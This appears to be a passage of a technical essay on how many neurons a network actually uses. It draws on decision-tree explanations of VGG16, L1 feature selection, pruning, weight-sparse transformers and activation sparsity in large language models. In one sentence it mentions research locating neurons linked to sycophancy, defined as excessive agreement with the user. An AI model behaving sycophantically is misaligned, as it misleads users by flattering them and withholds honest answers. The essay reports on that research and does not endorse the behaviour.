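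The choice of neurons matters, however. Hada and colleagues also trained a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum per class, with about 83% of its weights at zero. Its test error was 9.84%, close to the trees', but masks built from its weights failed for all 16 classes. Masks built from the CART tree also failed. The oblique tree's groups of neurons evidently correspond to something in g that an accurate classifier can easily fail to capture.

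Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán tried a narrower version of the masking test on their clothing classifier. They kept only the neurons that a particular node or branch of a tree uses and silenced the rest. The network could then recognize only some of the classes. Whether a group of neurons is enough depends on the task. For instance, a group that is enough to tell sneakers from bags may not be enough to recognize trousers.

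Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also used a tree to explain a mistake. Both the network and the tree had classified an oddly shaped bag as a shoe. The neurons with large weights at the relevant node receive input from the upper left of the picture, where a bag normally has a corner and a shoe has empty space. When they drew in the missing corner, both the tree and the network classified the picture as a bag. This is a single picture, but it tests the tree's explanation by changing the input rather than forcing activations to artificial values.

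### What the other 83% might be

Hada and colleagues say the unselected neurons in VGG16 may be "practically redundant" or may encode properties "useful for only a few specific instances". Neither possibility surprises them, since engineers can often remove much of a large network.

One reason to expect redundancy is that the L1 penalty does not favor spreading weight across neurons with similar signals. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, a, and the input to a node should be a. Any nonnegative weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1 will produce that input, and the L1 penalty is the same for all of them because w₁ + w₂ = 1. The training algorithm can therefore put all the weight on one neuron and none on the other.

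If the second neuron's activation is always 1.1 times the first's, the same output takes a weight of 1 on the first neuron alone or 1/1.1, about 0.91, on the second alone. The L1 penalty is smallest when the second neuron gets all the weight. The first carries exactly the same information and drops out only because its activations are about 9% smaller. A squared penalty would instead spread the weight over both, with about 0.45 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

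Researchers who study individual neurons have known about this problem for years. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), a study of neurons in language-processing networks, used the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, to avoid selecting only one neuron from a highly correlated group. The plain L1 penalty is still used, however. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) describes training an L1-penalized classifier and keeping every neuron with a positive weight to find neurons linked to repetition and to sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). A neuron that this method leaves out may carry the same signal as one it selects.

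The penalty doesn't explain everything. In another control experiment, Hada and colleagues mixed the 8,192 activations together by a rotation, which loses no information but turns each feature into a blend of many neurons. This could matter because a node may then need more features. For example, if two neurons' activations a and b are replaced with s = (a + b)/√2 and d = (a − b)/√2, a node that needed only a now needs both s and d, because a = (s + d)/√2.

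With the rotated features and λ = 1, the tree used all 8,192 features, compared with 1,366 before rotation, and had the same test error. The tree became sparse only at λ = 45, when it used 335 features and its error rose to 11.34%. With the original activations, a tree using 408 features had an error of 9.56%. So a strong penalty doesn't produce a small, accurate tree from every set of features. Individual neurons in VGG16 do line up with distinctions between the classes, which is why a tree can be accurate using a small fraction of them. The unselected neurons may line up with the same distinctions, but this experiment can't show whether they do, because the penalty would tend to drop duplicates.

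Hada and colleagues don't report an obvious control for the masking test, which is to keep a random 17% of the neurons. Their controls are trees from five random starting points, the CART tree, the rotated features and the linear classifier. If VGG16 also gave the same answers with 1,366 random neurons, its signals would be so widely duplicated that the tree's selection hardly mattered. If random neurons did much worse, the selected neurons would be an unusually informative group. The first reading would then need more care, since the other neurons couldn't simply be interchangeable with them.

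Comparing the trees from the five starting points could have helped here. Hada and colleagues say that all five led to very similar results, including similar masks, but they don't say how many neurons the trees had in common. Two random sets of 1,366 neurons would share about 228. An overlap near 228 would suggest that many different sets are equally good, while a nearly complete overlap would suggest that the selected neurons have something the others lack.

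### Sixteen classes and 3,200 pictures

Some of the unselected neurons may be useful for other tasks. Pretrained copies of VGG16 have usually been trained on the full ImageNet task, which has 1,000 classes. If this one was, it already had filters that helped to recognize mushrooms, violins and hundreds of other things before its 20 rounds of fine-tuning on 16 classes. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't remove filters just because their old classes are gone, so a neuron that isn't needed for the 16 classes could still be useful for the original 1,000.

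The 16 classes also seem fairly easy to separate from the activations of the last convolutional layer. A linear classifier that used all 8,192 activations had a test error of 8.04%, slightly above the 6.79% of VGG16's own three final layers. This makes it less surprising that a fraction of the activations is enough to classify the pictures. A harder task might need many more, but the study doesn't include one.

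The second reading, that the neurons matter for a few specific pictures, is harder to rule out. Hada and colleagues present the masking result as a confusion matrix, a grid whose rows are the classes the original network gave and whose columns are the classes the masked network gave. Each cell's color shows the share of its row's pictures that fall in that cell, from blue for 0 to yellow for 1. Their grid looks like a yellow diagonal on a blue background, the pattern expected if no answers change.

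A grid of this kind can show changes that a comparison of two error rates would miss. If the masked network fixed ten old mistakes and made ten new ones, the error rate would stay the same, but all twenty pictures would move off the diagonal. Small numbers of changed answers are nearly invisible in the grid, though. Each row covers about 200 test pictures, so one changed answer moves a cell by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. If four answers changed in every row, 64 pictures would have a new class, and the grid would still look clean. Hada and colleagues give no count of changed answers.

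Even a perfect diagonal would cover only the pictures in the data. The results are much the same on the 16,000 training pictures, but those come from the same source and show the same 16 kinds of objects. If a neuron is needed for only one photograph in 100,000, the test would probably miss it. The grid also records only the winning class, so it can't show whether the masked network was less confident, as it might be if the unselected neurons normally add to the winning score.

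### A sufficient set and the set in use

A set of neurons is sufficient for a given collection of inputs if the network gives the same answers when every other neuron in the layer is set to zero. The masking test shows that the 1,366 neurons are very close to sufficient. The task therefore requires at most roughly that many neurons, and may require fewer. The tree with 408 neurons is some evidence that it does, but Hada and colleagues report the masking test only for the larger set.

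The neurons in use are those whose activations affect the calculation when the network runs normally. The four-neuron network from the first section shows how much they can differ from a set that is sufficient to produce the same answers. Keeping only Twin 1 and the Rare neuron gives scores of 1, 0 and −2 on the three inputs, so the answers are still "yes", "no" and "no". Keeping only Twin 2 and the Rare neuron gives the same scores. Each pair is therefore sufficient, but each leaves out a twin that supplies half of the score on input A when the whole network runs. A sparse tree could select either twin, and either choice would pass a masking test.

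VGG16 may well have many such neurons. Its first layer after the convolutions gives each of the 8,192 neurons its own 4,096 outgoing weights, and nothing in the training that Hada and colleagues describe forces those weights to zero. When an unselected neuron is active, its signal normally enters the next layer's sums and may change the network's internal scores even if the answer stays the same. In the tree, an unselected neuron has a weight of exactly zero at every node, so its activity has no effect.

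This is also why an accurate tree can differ from the layers it replaces. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call their trees "approximately functionally equivalent" to the layers, meaning that their answers nearly always match on the training and test data. They explicitly don't mean that the two are the same mathematical function, and they argue that requiring this would be excessive because real pictures occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Their standard is reasonable for replacing part of a network with something faster, but meeting it doesn't establish that the network arrives at its answers in the same way as the tree, or from the same neurons.

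A reverse masking test, which Hada and colleagues don't report doing, would help to separate these possibilities by silencing the 1,366 selected neurons and running VGG16 on the other 6,826. If the answers stayed the same, either group would be sufficient without the other, and the unselected neurons could fully replace the selected ones. If the answers changed drastically, the selected neurons would be supplying something that the others combined can't replace.

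## Does a neuron select a few of its inputs, as a decision node does?

Ordinary training doesn't make a neuron select its inputs the way a sparse decision node does. Both compute a weighted sum and compare it with a cutoff. But in the best tree for Fashion-MNIST, an average node gives a weight of exactly zero to 71% of the features, while a neuron normally has a nonzero weight on every input. If the neuron is selective, it must be because some weights matter more than others.

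The size of a weight is a poor measure of how much an input affects a neuron, because the neuron multiplies the weight by the input. Suppose a neuron takes in a person's age in years, with a weight of 1, and income in dollars, with a weight of 0.01. A 10-year difference in age changes the sum by 10, while a $20,000 difference in income changes it by 200, so income has the larger effect despite its smaller weight. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs to avoid this, but the activations inside the network can still differ widely in range.

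### What training does to an uninformative input

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes a weight in proportion to its input multiplied by how fast the loss changes as the neuron's sum rises. If the input is always zero, the weight keeps the random value it had before training. For example, the corner pixels are zero in every MNIST picture, but each first-layer neuron in a fully connected network still has weights on them. These weights have no effect on MNIST pictures, but they would affect a picture with ink in a corner.

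Random inputs are different because training can shrink their weights toward zero. Suppose the neuron's sum is the network's prediction, the loss is half the squared error, and one input is pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Any nonzero weight on that input makes the predictions noisier. With unlimited data, the average gradient for the weight equals the weight itself, so each small step shrinks it by the same fraction, and it approaches zero without reaching it.

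With only n examples, the weight doesn't even approach zero, because the noise correlates slightly with the answers by chance. If the part of the answers that the other inputs can't explain has a variance of 1, the weight settles at roughly 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. One such weight adds only about 1/n to the squared error on new data, but d of them add about d/n, or 0.1 for 1,000 noise inputs and 10,000 examples. If the number of noise inputs doubles, keeping this extra error constant takes twice as many examples.

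L2 weight decay, the usual penalty on the weights of neural networks, is the squared penalty from the section on trees. It shrinks useful weights and chance weights by the same proportion, so neither kind becomes zero, whereas an L1 penalty can set the chance weights to exactly zero. (Plain gradient descent would make such a weight hop back and forth across zero, so programs for L1-penalized models usually set a weight to zero when a step would change its sign.)

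To remove the noise inputs, the L1 penalty only has to exceed the largest of their chance correlations, which grows very slowly with the number of inputs. With 10,000 examples, the largest chance correlation is typically about 0.034 among 1,000 noise inputs and about 0.05 among a million.

### Learners that are indifferent to rotation

In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) proved a general version of this contrast for yes/no classification. A learning method is rotationally invariant if rotating all training and test inputs in the same way does not change its predictions. The control experiment on VGG16 used such a rotation to mix the neurons' activations.

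The L1 and L2 penalties also differ under rotation. Rotating the weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares stays at 1, so the L2 penalty is the same for both. The sum of absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41, so the L1 penalty is lower for the weights that use a single feature. Ng's examples of rotationally invariant methods include logistic regression with an L2 penalty and neural networks trained by backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, as long as the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty and decision trees with one feature per node are not rotationally invariant.

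Ng's theorem concerns a problem that a single CART node can solve, in which the answer is "yes" whenever the first of d features is above a threshold. Rotating the inputs can turn this into a problem where the answer depends on a weighted sum of all d features. A rotationally invariant method must do equally well on both problems. But in the worst case, any method needs at least about d/ε examples to learn an arbitrary weighted sum with an error rate of ε. A rotationally invariant method therefore needs that many examples for the one-feature problem too.

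A good feature-selection method needs only about log d examples for the same problem, roughly because it only has to identify which feature matters. Ten yes/no answers are enough to pick one of 1,000 features, and eleven are enough for 2,000. Ng also proved that the number of examples L1-penalized logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, Ng raised the total number of features to 1,000. The error stayed low with the L1 penalty, but with the L2 penalty it rapidly approached 50%, which is no better than guessing.

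The lower bound is a worst-case result, so networks may still do well on some problems with irrelevant inputs. It also applies only to rotationally invariant learning methods. A convolutional layer isn't rotationally invariant, because it depends on which pixels are neighbors. Neither is the training method Adam, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

*Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends the result to noisy data. When yes/no training labels are drawn at random from probabilities that depend on only a few inputs, any rotationally invariant method has an excess error of at least order (d − 1)/n, the same dependence on d and n as in the noise example above.

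*Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) tests the idea on Fashion-MNIST with an ordinary fully connected network and a "spindly" one, which replaces each weight with the product of two trainable numbers. When both numbers are near zero, their product barely changes during training, so the spindly network tends to leave weak inputs with tiny weights. Both networks reached 85% accuracy on the original pictures. When the experimenters added as many random noise pixels as real ones, the ordinary network had more trouble ignoring the noise. So gradient descent can favor a few inputs without any penalty, depending on how the network represents its weights.

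### Uninformative columns in tables

Tables are the natural place to test this on real data, because each column has its own meaning, such as age or weight, and many columns may be useless for a given prediction. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared trees and neural networks on 45 datasets, mostly with up to 10,000 training rows. Trees performed better, partly because of uninformative columns.

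Grinsztajn and colleagues first ranked the columns of each classification dataset by importance and dropped the least important ones. Gradient-boosted trees, which are built in sequence so that each tree corrects the errors of those before it, lost little accuracy when up to half the columns were gone. To test whether the dropped columns were uninformative or only repeated information in the remaining ones, they also trained boosted trees on the dropped columns alone. These trees did very badly with the bottom 20% of columns and still rather badly with the bottom half, which suggests that most of those columns were uninformative and not just redundant. However, both the ranking and the test used trees, so a column that only a network could exploit would also have counted as uninformative.

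Removing these columns narrowed the gap between trees and a ResNet (here a fully connected network with shortcuts between its layers), while adding columns of random numbers widened it. The extra columns hurt the FT-Transformer less than they hurt the ResNet. The FT-Transformer first processes each column separately, so it isn't rotationally invariant.

Grinsztajn and colleagues then rotated the data at random. The ResNet's accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of the other models fell so far that the ranking reversed, with the neural networks ahead of the trees. Trees do well on tables partly because the original columns are a good set of features to select from, and rotation removes that advantage.

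### Tabular foundation models

Those results describe the networks of 2022. The strongest networks for tables now are foundation models, which learn from a huge number of other tables before they are applied to a new one. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* that three of them, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, match or surpass specialized models without any training on the task. But they don't win everywhere, as *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports.

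TabPFN takes in a whole table at once, including the labeled rows, and fills in the missing labels without changing its weights. In *TabPFN* (2022), adding uninformative columns reduced the first version's accuracy, while the accuracy of LightGBM, a program for boosted trees, stayed roughly constant. The paper suggested including more such columns in the artificial tables used to train TabPFN.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained a new version on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, their program draws a random network of causes and effects, runs random numbers through it, and picks some points in the network as columns and another as the label. Some columns can therefore have little or no connection to the label, and the model has to learn to find the ones that are connected. To test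 the model, Hollmann and colleagues added copies of existing columns with the values shuffled between rows, which kept the values realistic but removed their information about the label. The new version was no more vulnerable to these added columns than the methods they compared it with.

To find where this selection happens, Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, gave TabPFN artificial tables with 1,500 labeled rows and two informative columns. They added random columns to raise the total from 4 to 512, and TabPFN's ability to tell the two classes apart stayed high. They also measured attention, the weights, summing to 1, that a transformer gives to the items it combines. In a table with eight columns, attention was spread across the columns in the middle layers and settled mostly on the two informative ones in the last layer. In the wider tables, the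 informative columns still ranked first and second in attention.

This is much closer to a decision node's choice of features than anything in an ordinary fully connected network, but it differs in two ways. Standard attention gives every item a share above zero, so the random columns never drop out completely, and their combined share can grow as their number rises. The selection also depends on the table as well as the weights. The same weights can give a column most of the attention in one table and almost none in the next, whereas a trained decision node tests the same features on every input that reaches it.

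A model can attend to a column and still make little use of it, so Hu and Ghelichi also estimated each column's contribution to the predictions in the eight-column table. The random columns contributed almost nothing. However, all of their tables were artificial, and random columns are easier to recognize than the messy ones in real data. Performance still held up when they replaced up to 128 of the random columns with distorted versions of the informative ones.

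The training tables limit this skill. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, describe TabPFNv2 as unsuited to tables with more than about 500 columns. Such tables are common in biology, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. They attribute the limit to a lack of training on wide tables, not a lack of capacity. They therefore took artificial tables with 50 to 350 columns and widened them to as many as 8,000 by adding noisy mixtures of a few existing columns. After 10,000 further training steps on such tables, the model could handle more than 30,000 columns and was more robust to noise. So a network can learn to select its inputs, but this one learned to do so from examples that required it.

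### Removing connections after training

Engineers can prune a network by setting some of its nonzero weights to zero, so that neurons use fewer of their inputs. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing the smallest weights and retraining eliminated about 90% of the parameters of image models without hurting accuracy.

A small network for MNIST digits has two layers of 32 neurons, ten outputs and 26,432 weights, and classifies over 95% of test digits correctly. Researchers cut it to 539 weights, about 2%, and retrained these from their original starting values. The pruned network classified 90.5% correctly, roughly double the original error rate. Even if all 539 weights were in the first layer, its neurons would use an average of only 17 of the 784 pixels each, fewer than any node in the Fashion-MNIST trees above.

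In a second version, the researchers left the first layer whole and cut the later layers more heavily. Accuracy rose to 93.5%, which suggests that many of the pixel weights removed in the first version had been useful.

The same researchers also pruned an agent trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, in a simple control task called CartPole. The agent receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. After pruning, it didn't use the cart's velocity at all and still got the maximum score. The cart's velocity had become an unselected feature in the strictest sense, as if every node of a decision tree had given it a weight of zero. But the score is capped, so we can't tell from it whether using the cart's velocity would have made the balancing steadier.

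### Connections that training can't set separately

Pruning a weight tests whether the network can do without it, but doesn't explain why training left it there. Turner and colleagues studied that question in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough for them to measure the effects of individual connections.

The components of this model communicate through a residual stream of 256 numbers. One component writes to the stream and another reads from it, so multiplying the first's writing weights by the second's reading weights gives the direct effect of the first on the second. Turner and colleagues call this product a virtual weight. They calculated virtual weights between words, positions, attention heads, possible next words and 4,096 learned concepts that stand in for the model's neurons. The model has about 331 million of these virtual weights, over 100 times its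 number of parameters.

They judged each virtual weight by its "effectiveness", which is how much it changes the model's predicted probabilities, and its "helpfulness", which is how much the loss rises without it. The word ACETYLCHOLINE shows why both matter. After the fragment "IN", the model should predict "E". But among the direct weights from "IN" to possible next fragments, the largest is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Other parts of the model usually outweigh it, so it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

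The model is far more selective when measured by its effects than by the size of its weights. Among the direct weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the largest.

Turner and colleagues call irrelevant or harmful connections like the one to "utions" interference weights. They attribute them to superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. Here the sharing happens in the residual stream. Training can adjust only 2.9 million parameters, so it can't set 331 million virtual weights independently. Weakening the link from "IN" to "utions" would also change links that the model needs. A decision node doesn't have this problem, because changing its weight on one feature doesn't change the others.

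Many of the connections hardly matter. When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70% of the virtual weights, the loss rose by only about 0.01 nats. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for assigning equal probability to every possible next fragment. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. With only 1% of the virtual weights left, performance was significantly worse.

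But the remaining network is far from sparse. Keeping 30% of the virtual weights still leaves about 99 million, or about 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average and 12.7% were dead. Just 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but reaching 99% takes 13.6%. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model would look sparser if described using better-chosen concepts. That is plausible, given how much the choice of features affected the sparsity of the VGG16 trees.

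### Forcing a network to be sparse

The alternative is to impose selection during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. At that sparsity, a neuron with 2,000 available inputs would use about two of them on average.

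The constraint makes it much easier to isolate the part of a model that performs a task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could still perform it when they fixed every other component at its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

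The surviving weights also seem more meaningful individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of them can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which some small circuits from weight-sparse models didn't faithfully reflect the models' computation.

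Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that training leaves many dead neurons. For a given total number of weights, including zeros, making a model sparser makes its predictions worse. So the small weights in an ordinary network together let it do more with the same number of neurons.

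As in the trees, the number of inputs per neuron is partly the experimenters' choice. Gao and colleagues fixed the same share of nonzero weights for every matrix in advance, even though neurons in some matrices might have needed more inputs than neurons in others. Their results show that neurons can work with very few inputs, but not how many an unconstrained neuron needs.

### Many tasks for the same neuron

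In a weight-sparse neuron, as in a decision node, an input with a weight of exactly zero cannot affect the sum. But a decision node handles only the examples that reach it, so the node that separates sneakers from bags can ignore features that matter for trousers, which other nodes handle. A neuron in an ordinary network runs on every example, and all the tasks that depend on it share one set of weights.

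The circuit that closes quotation marks illustrates this, even though its model is extremely sparse. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 have nonzero weights but aren't needed for this task. Some may be useless, and others may serve different tasks on different code, so a count of nonzero weights can greatly overstate how many connections matter for a given input.

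## How many neurons does a network need for one input?

A language model usually needs only a minority of its neurons to process a single token. Measurements range from under 1% in some layers to more than a third of a whole model, partly because models differ and researchers use different tests of what a model needs. Researchers measure activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are zero on a given input or that they can set to zero for that input without much harm.

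A decision tree is sparse in this sense by design. Each input follows a single path, so in a full tree with ten levels of tests it passes through 10 of the 1,023 decision nodes, or about 1%. The tree never computes the other tests, whereas an ordinary network computes every neuron's weighted sum before it is clear which neurons are inactive.

### Counting exact zeros

For any one input, a ReLU network needs at most the neurons with nonzero activations, because removing a neuron whose activation is already zero doesn't change the output.

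In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) measured how many activations were zero in three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. The average was 97% in OPT, which uses ReLU, 1% in Falcon, which uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and 0% in Llama, which uses SwiGLU.

Most of this difference between Falcon and OPT comes from the activation function. When Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced Falcon's GELU with ReLU and trained the model on another 30 billion tokens, 94% of its activations were zero, and its average score on nine tasks fell only from 66.8% to 65.2%. The same procedure raised Llama's share of zeros from 0% to 62% and lowered its score from 68.4% to 67.1%. The distribution of the neurons' weighted sums changed little during the extra training, so most of Falcon's neurons must have had low sums, and contributed little, before the switch too.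 Counting zeros didn't reveal this because GELU turns low sums into small numbers instead of zeros.

Training can also greatly reduce the number of active neurons. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), models trained with an L1 penalty average fewer than 30 nonzero neurons per layer. The count depends on the token and is highest for informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". *BitSparse* (2026) counts zeros in Nemotron-H-8B over about a million tokens. Because an average can hide inputs that use many more neurons, it reports each layer's sparsity on its least sparse passage as well as its average sparsity.

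### Keeping the strongest activations

For gated units such as SwiGLU, researchers instead set the weakest activations on each token to zero, increasing the number until the model's performance falls by a preset amount.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) use a rule called top-p to decide how many activations to keep. The rule keeps the smallest set of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the layer's total. For example, if a layer's activations are 5, −3, 1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, their absolute values add up to 10. With p = 0.9, the rule keeps 5, −3 and 1 and sets the other three to zero. With p = 0.8, it keeps only 5 and −3.

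A model's critical sparsity is the largest share of zeros at which it keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. Across the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models generally had higher critical sparsity. Even under this fixed rule, the number of neurons a model needs per input also depends on the task. For LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in a whole text gradually over many passes, critical sparsity was 51% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

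Activation size is also a rough basis for choosing neurons, because a neuron with a weak activation and a long output vector can matter more than one with a strong activation and a short vector. A better ranking might achieve the same result with fewer neurons, so Szatkowski and colleagues describe their sparsity figures as lower bounds.

Finding the strongest activations normally requires computing all of them, which is over two-thirds of the work in a gated layer, according to Szatkowski and colleagues. Some engineers therefore train a small additional network to predict which neurons will matter, so that the model can skip the others. This prediction, which can be wrong, selects neurons much as a test in a decision tree selects a branch.

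### Goodfire's experiment on Qwen3.6

Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, measured the damage by the rise in the model's loss. Loss is more sensitive than accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which changes only when the model picks a different answer.

Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Most of its neurons belong to small groups called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. The other experts don't run, so the router works much like a decision node. Each layer also has a shared expert, which runs on every token.

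In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. For each token, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 neurons (7.8%) with the strongest activations, positive or negative, and set the rest to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The loss rose by 2.9%.

The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If the full model's loss were 2 nats, a 2.9% rise would be 0.058 nats, and the typical probability of the correct token would be about 6% lower. That is a small average drop given how many neurons were removed, but we can't tell from an average whether predictions got much worse for a few tokens than for the rest.

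As in the masking test on VGG16, the removed neurons can't have compensated for one another, because the experiment removes all the weak activations at once. Tigges and colleagues also report that a typical neuron exerts most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which happens on roughly 6% of tokens.

The 7.8% figure is calculated from a total that leaves out neurons in the experts the router didn't choose. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a related model that Szatkowski and colleagues tested, runs 8 of its 128 experts on each token. If it also needed 7.8% of the neurons in those 8 experts, it would need about 0.5% of all the expert neurons in the layer.

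### A smaller share but a larger number

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November 2026, tested whether the result holds for other models. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured the share of neurons that each model has to keep per token. The 23 models range from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six are mixtures of experts, and the other 17 are dense, meaning every neuron runs on every token.

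In all four dense families, the share falls as the models get larger. In Gemma 3, it falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons in that share rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token across all layers.

The number of neurons needed can grow while their share of the total falls because the total grows much faster than the share shrinks. If 14,000 neurons are 37.9% of the total, the smallest model has about 14,000 / 0.379 ≈ 37,000 neurons. The largest has about 286,000 / 0.215 ≈ 1.33 million, or 36 times as many. Its share is 21.5 / 37.9 ≈ 0.57 times that of the smallest model, so the number needed grows by a factor of 36 × 0.57, or about 20. The number of neurons not needed for a token grows even faster, from about 23,000 to over a million.

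| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100 times | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23 times | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7 times | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4 times | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

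Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how many neurons a model uses, because model families differ considerably at similar sizes. The smallest Granite model, with 2 billion parameters, needs more neurons per token than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

The fixed 2.9% limit is also somewhat stricter for larger models, because they usually start with a lower loss. The limit allows a rise of 0.087 nats from a loss of 3 nats, but only 0.058 nats from a loss of 2. This may inflate the counts for the larger models a little, though it is unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase. The stricter limit also makes the fall in the share more convincing, since the larger models kept a smaller share of their neurons despite it.

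Whether large models count as sparser depends on the purpose. They need a smaller share of their neurons for each input, which helps an engineer who wants to skip unneeded work. But someone trying to follow a computation neuron by neuron has to deal with the total number needed, and 286,000 neurons for a single token is far too many to read through.

### The shared expert and the router

inneratom-ai also recalculated Goodfire's figure with the shared expert included. Its neurons run on every token, and Tigges and colleagues kept all of them, so they belong both among the neurons kept and in the total. This raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. A shared expert with 512 neurons would give that result:

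(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) = 832 / 4,608 ≈ 18%

However, the model doesn't need the whole shared expert, because some of its activations are weak too. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% limit, or about 550 of the 4,608 per layer. The corrected share is about 1.5 times Goodfire's, but the model still does nearly as well without most of its active neurons.

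The router makes it hard to judge how selective expert neurons are, which is a separate question from how many the model needs. Expert neurons look unusually selective because each one's strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but each neuron runs only on the tokens that the router sends to its expert. If an expert received only the names of weekdays, every neuron in it would respond most strongly to weekday names, even if it would have responded more strongly to other words.

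To check for this effect, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens in two mixture-of-experts models with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, so much of their apparent selectivity in those two models comes from the sorting.

The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on that model, whose choice of expert depends much less on which token it is handling. Earlier studies also disagree about how routers choose experts in general. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) notes that some link the choice to the subject of the text and others to the identity of the token.

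### The neurons behind one behavior

These counts cover everything a model does to predict the next token. A single narrow behavior needs far fewer neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found by tracing circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should score "are" higher than "is", and they measured the difference between the two scores.

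To find the circuit, they compared each sentence with a version in which the subject was switched between singular and plural, for example to "The parent". They estimated each neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by how steeply the score difference responds to that activation. They then kept the neurons with the largest estimated effects, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the result on sentences they hadn't used to select the neurons.

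Two measures show how well a circuit accounts for the behavior. Let m(full) be the score difference in the intact model and m(none) the difference when every neuron is at its average. Faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

where m(circuit) is the difference when only the circuit's neurons keep their normal activations. Completeness uses the same formula, but with only the neurons outside the circuit keeping theirs. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so it is enough for the behavior and nothing outside it can take over.

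Suppose the intact model gives "are" a 5-point lead over the alternative, and the lead falls to 1 point when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives a 4.8-point lead, its faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.95. If the rest of the network alone gives a 1.2-point lead, the completeness is (1.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.05.

Arora and colleagues reached nearly perfect values on both measures with about 200 neurons. They compared these neuron circuits with circuits built from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a long learned list, in the hope that each item stands for one concept. With a better way of estimating effects, the two kinds of circuit were about the same size, although many researchers had assumed that the autoencoder circuits would be much smaller. With an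 older method, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger. In tests on two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with sparse autoencoders.

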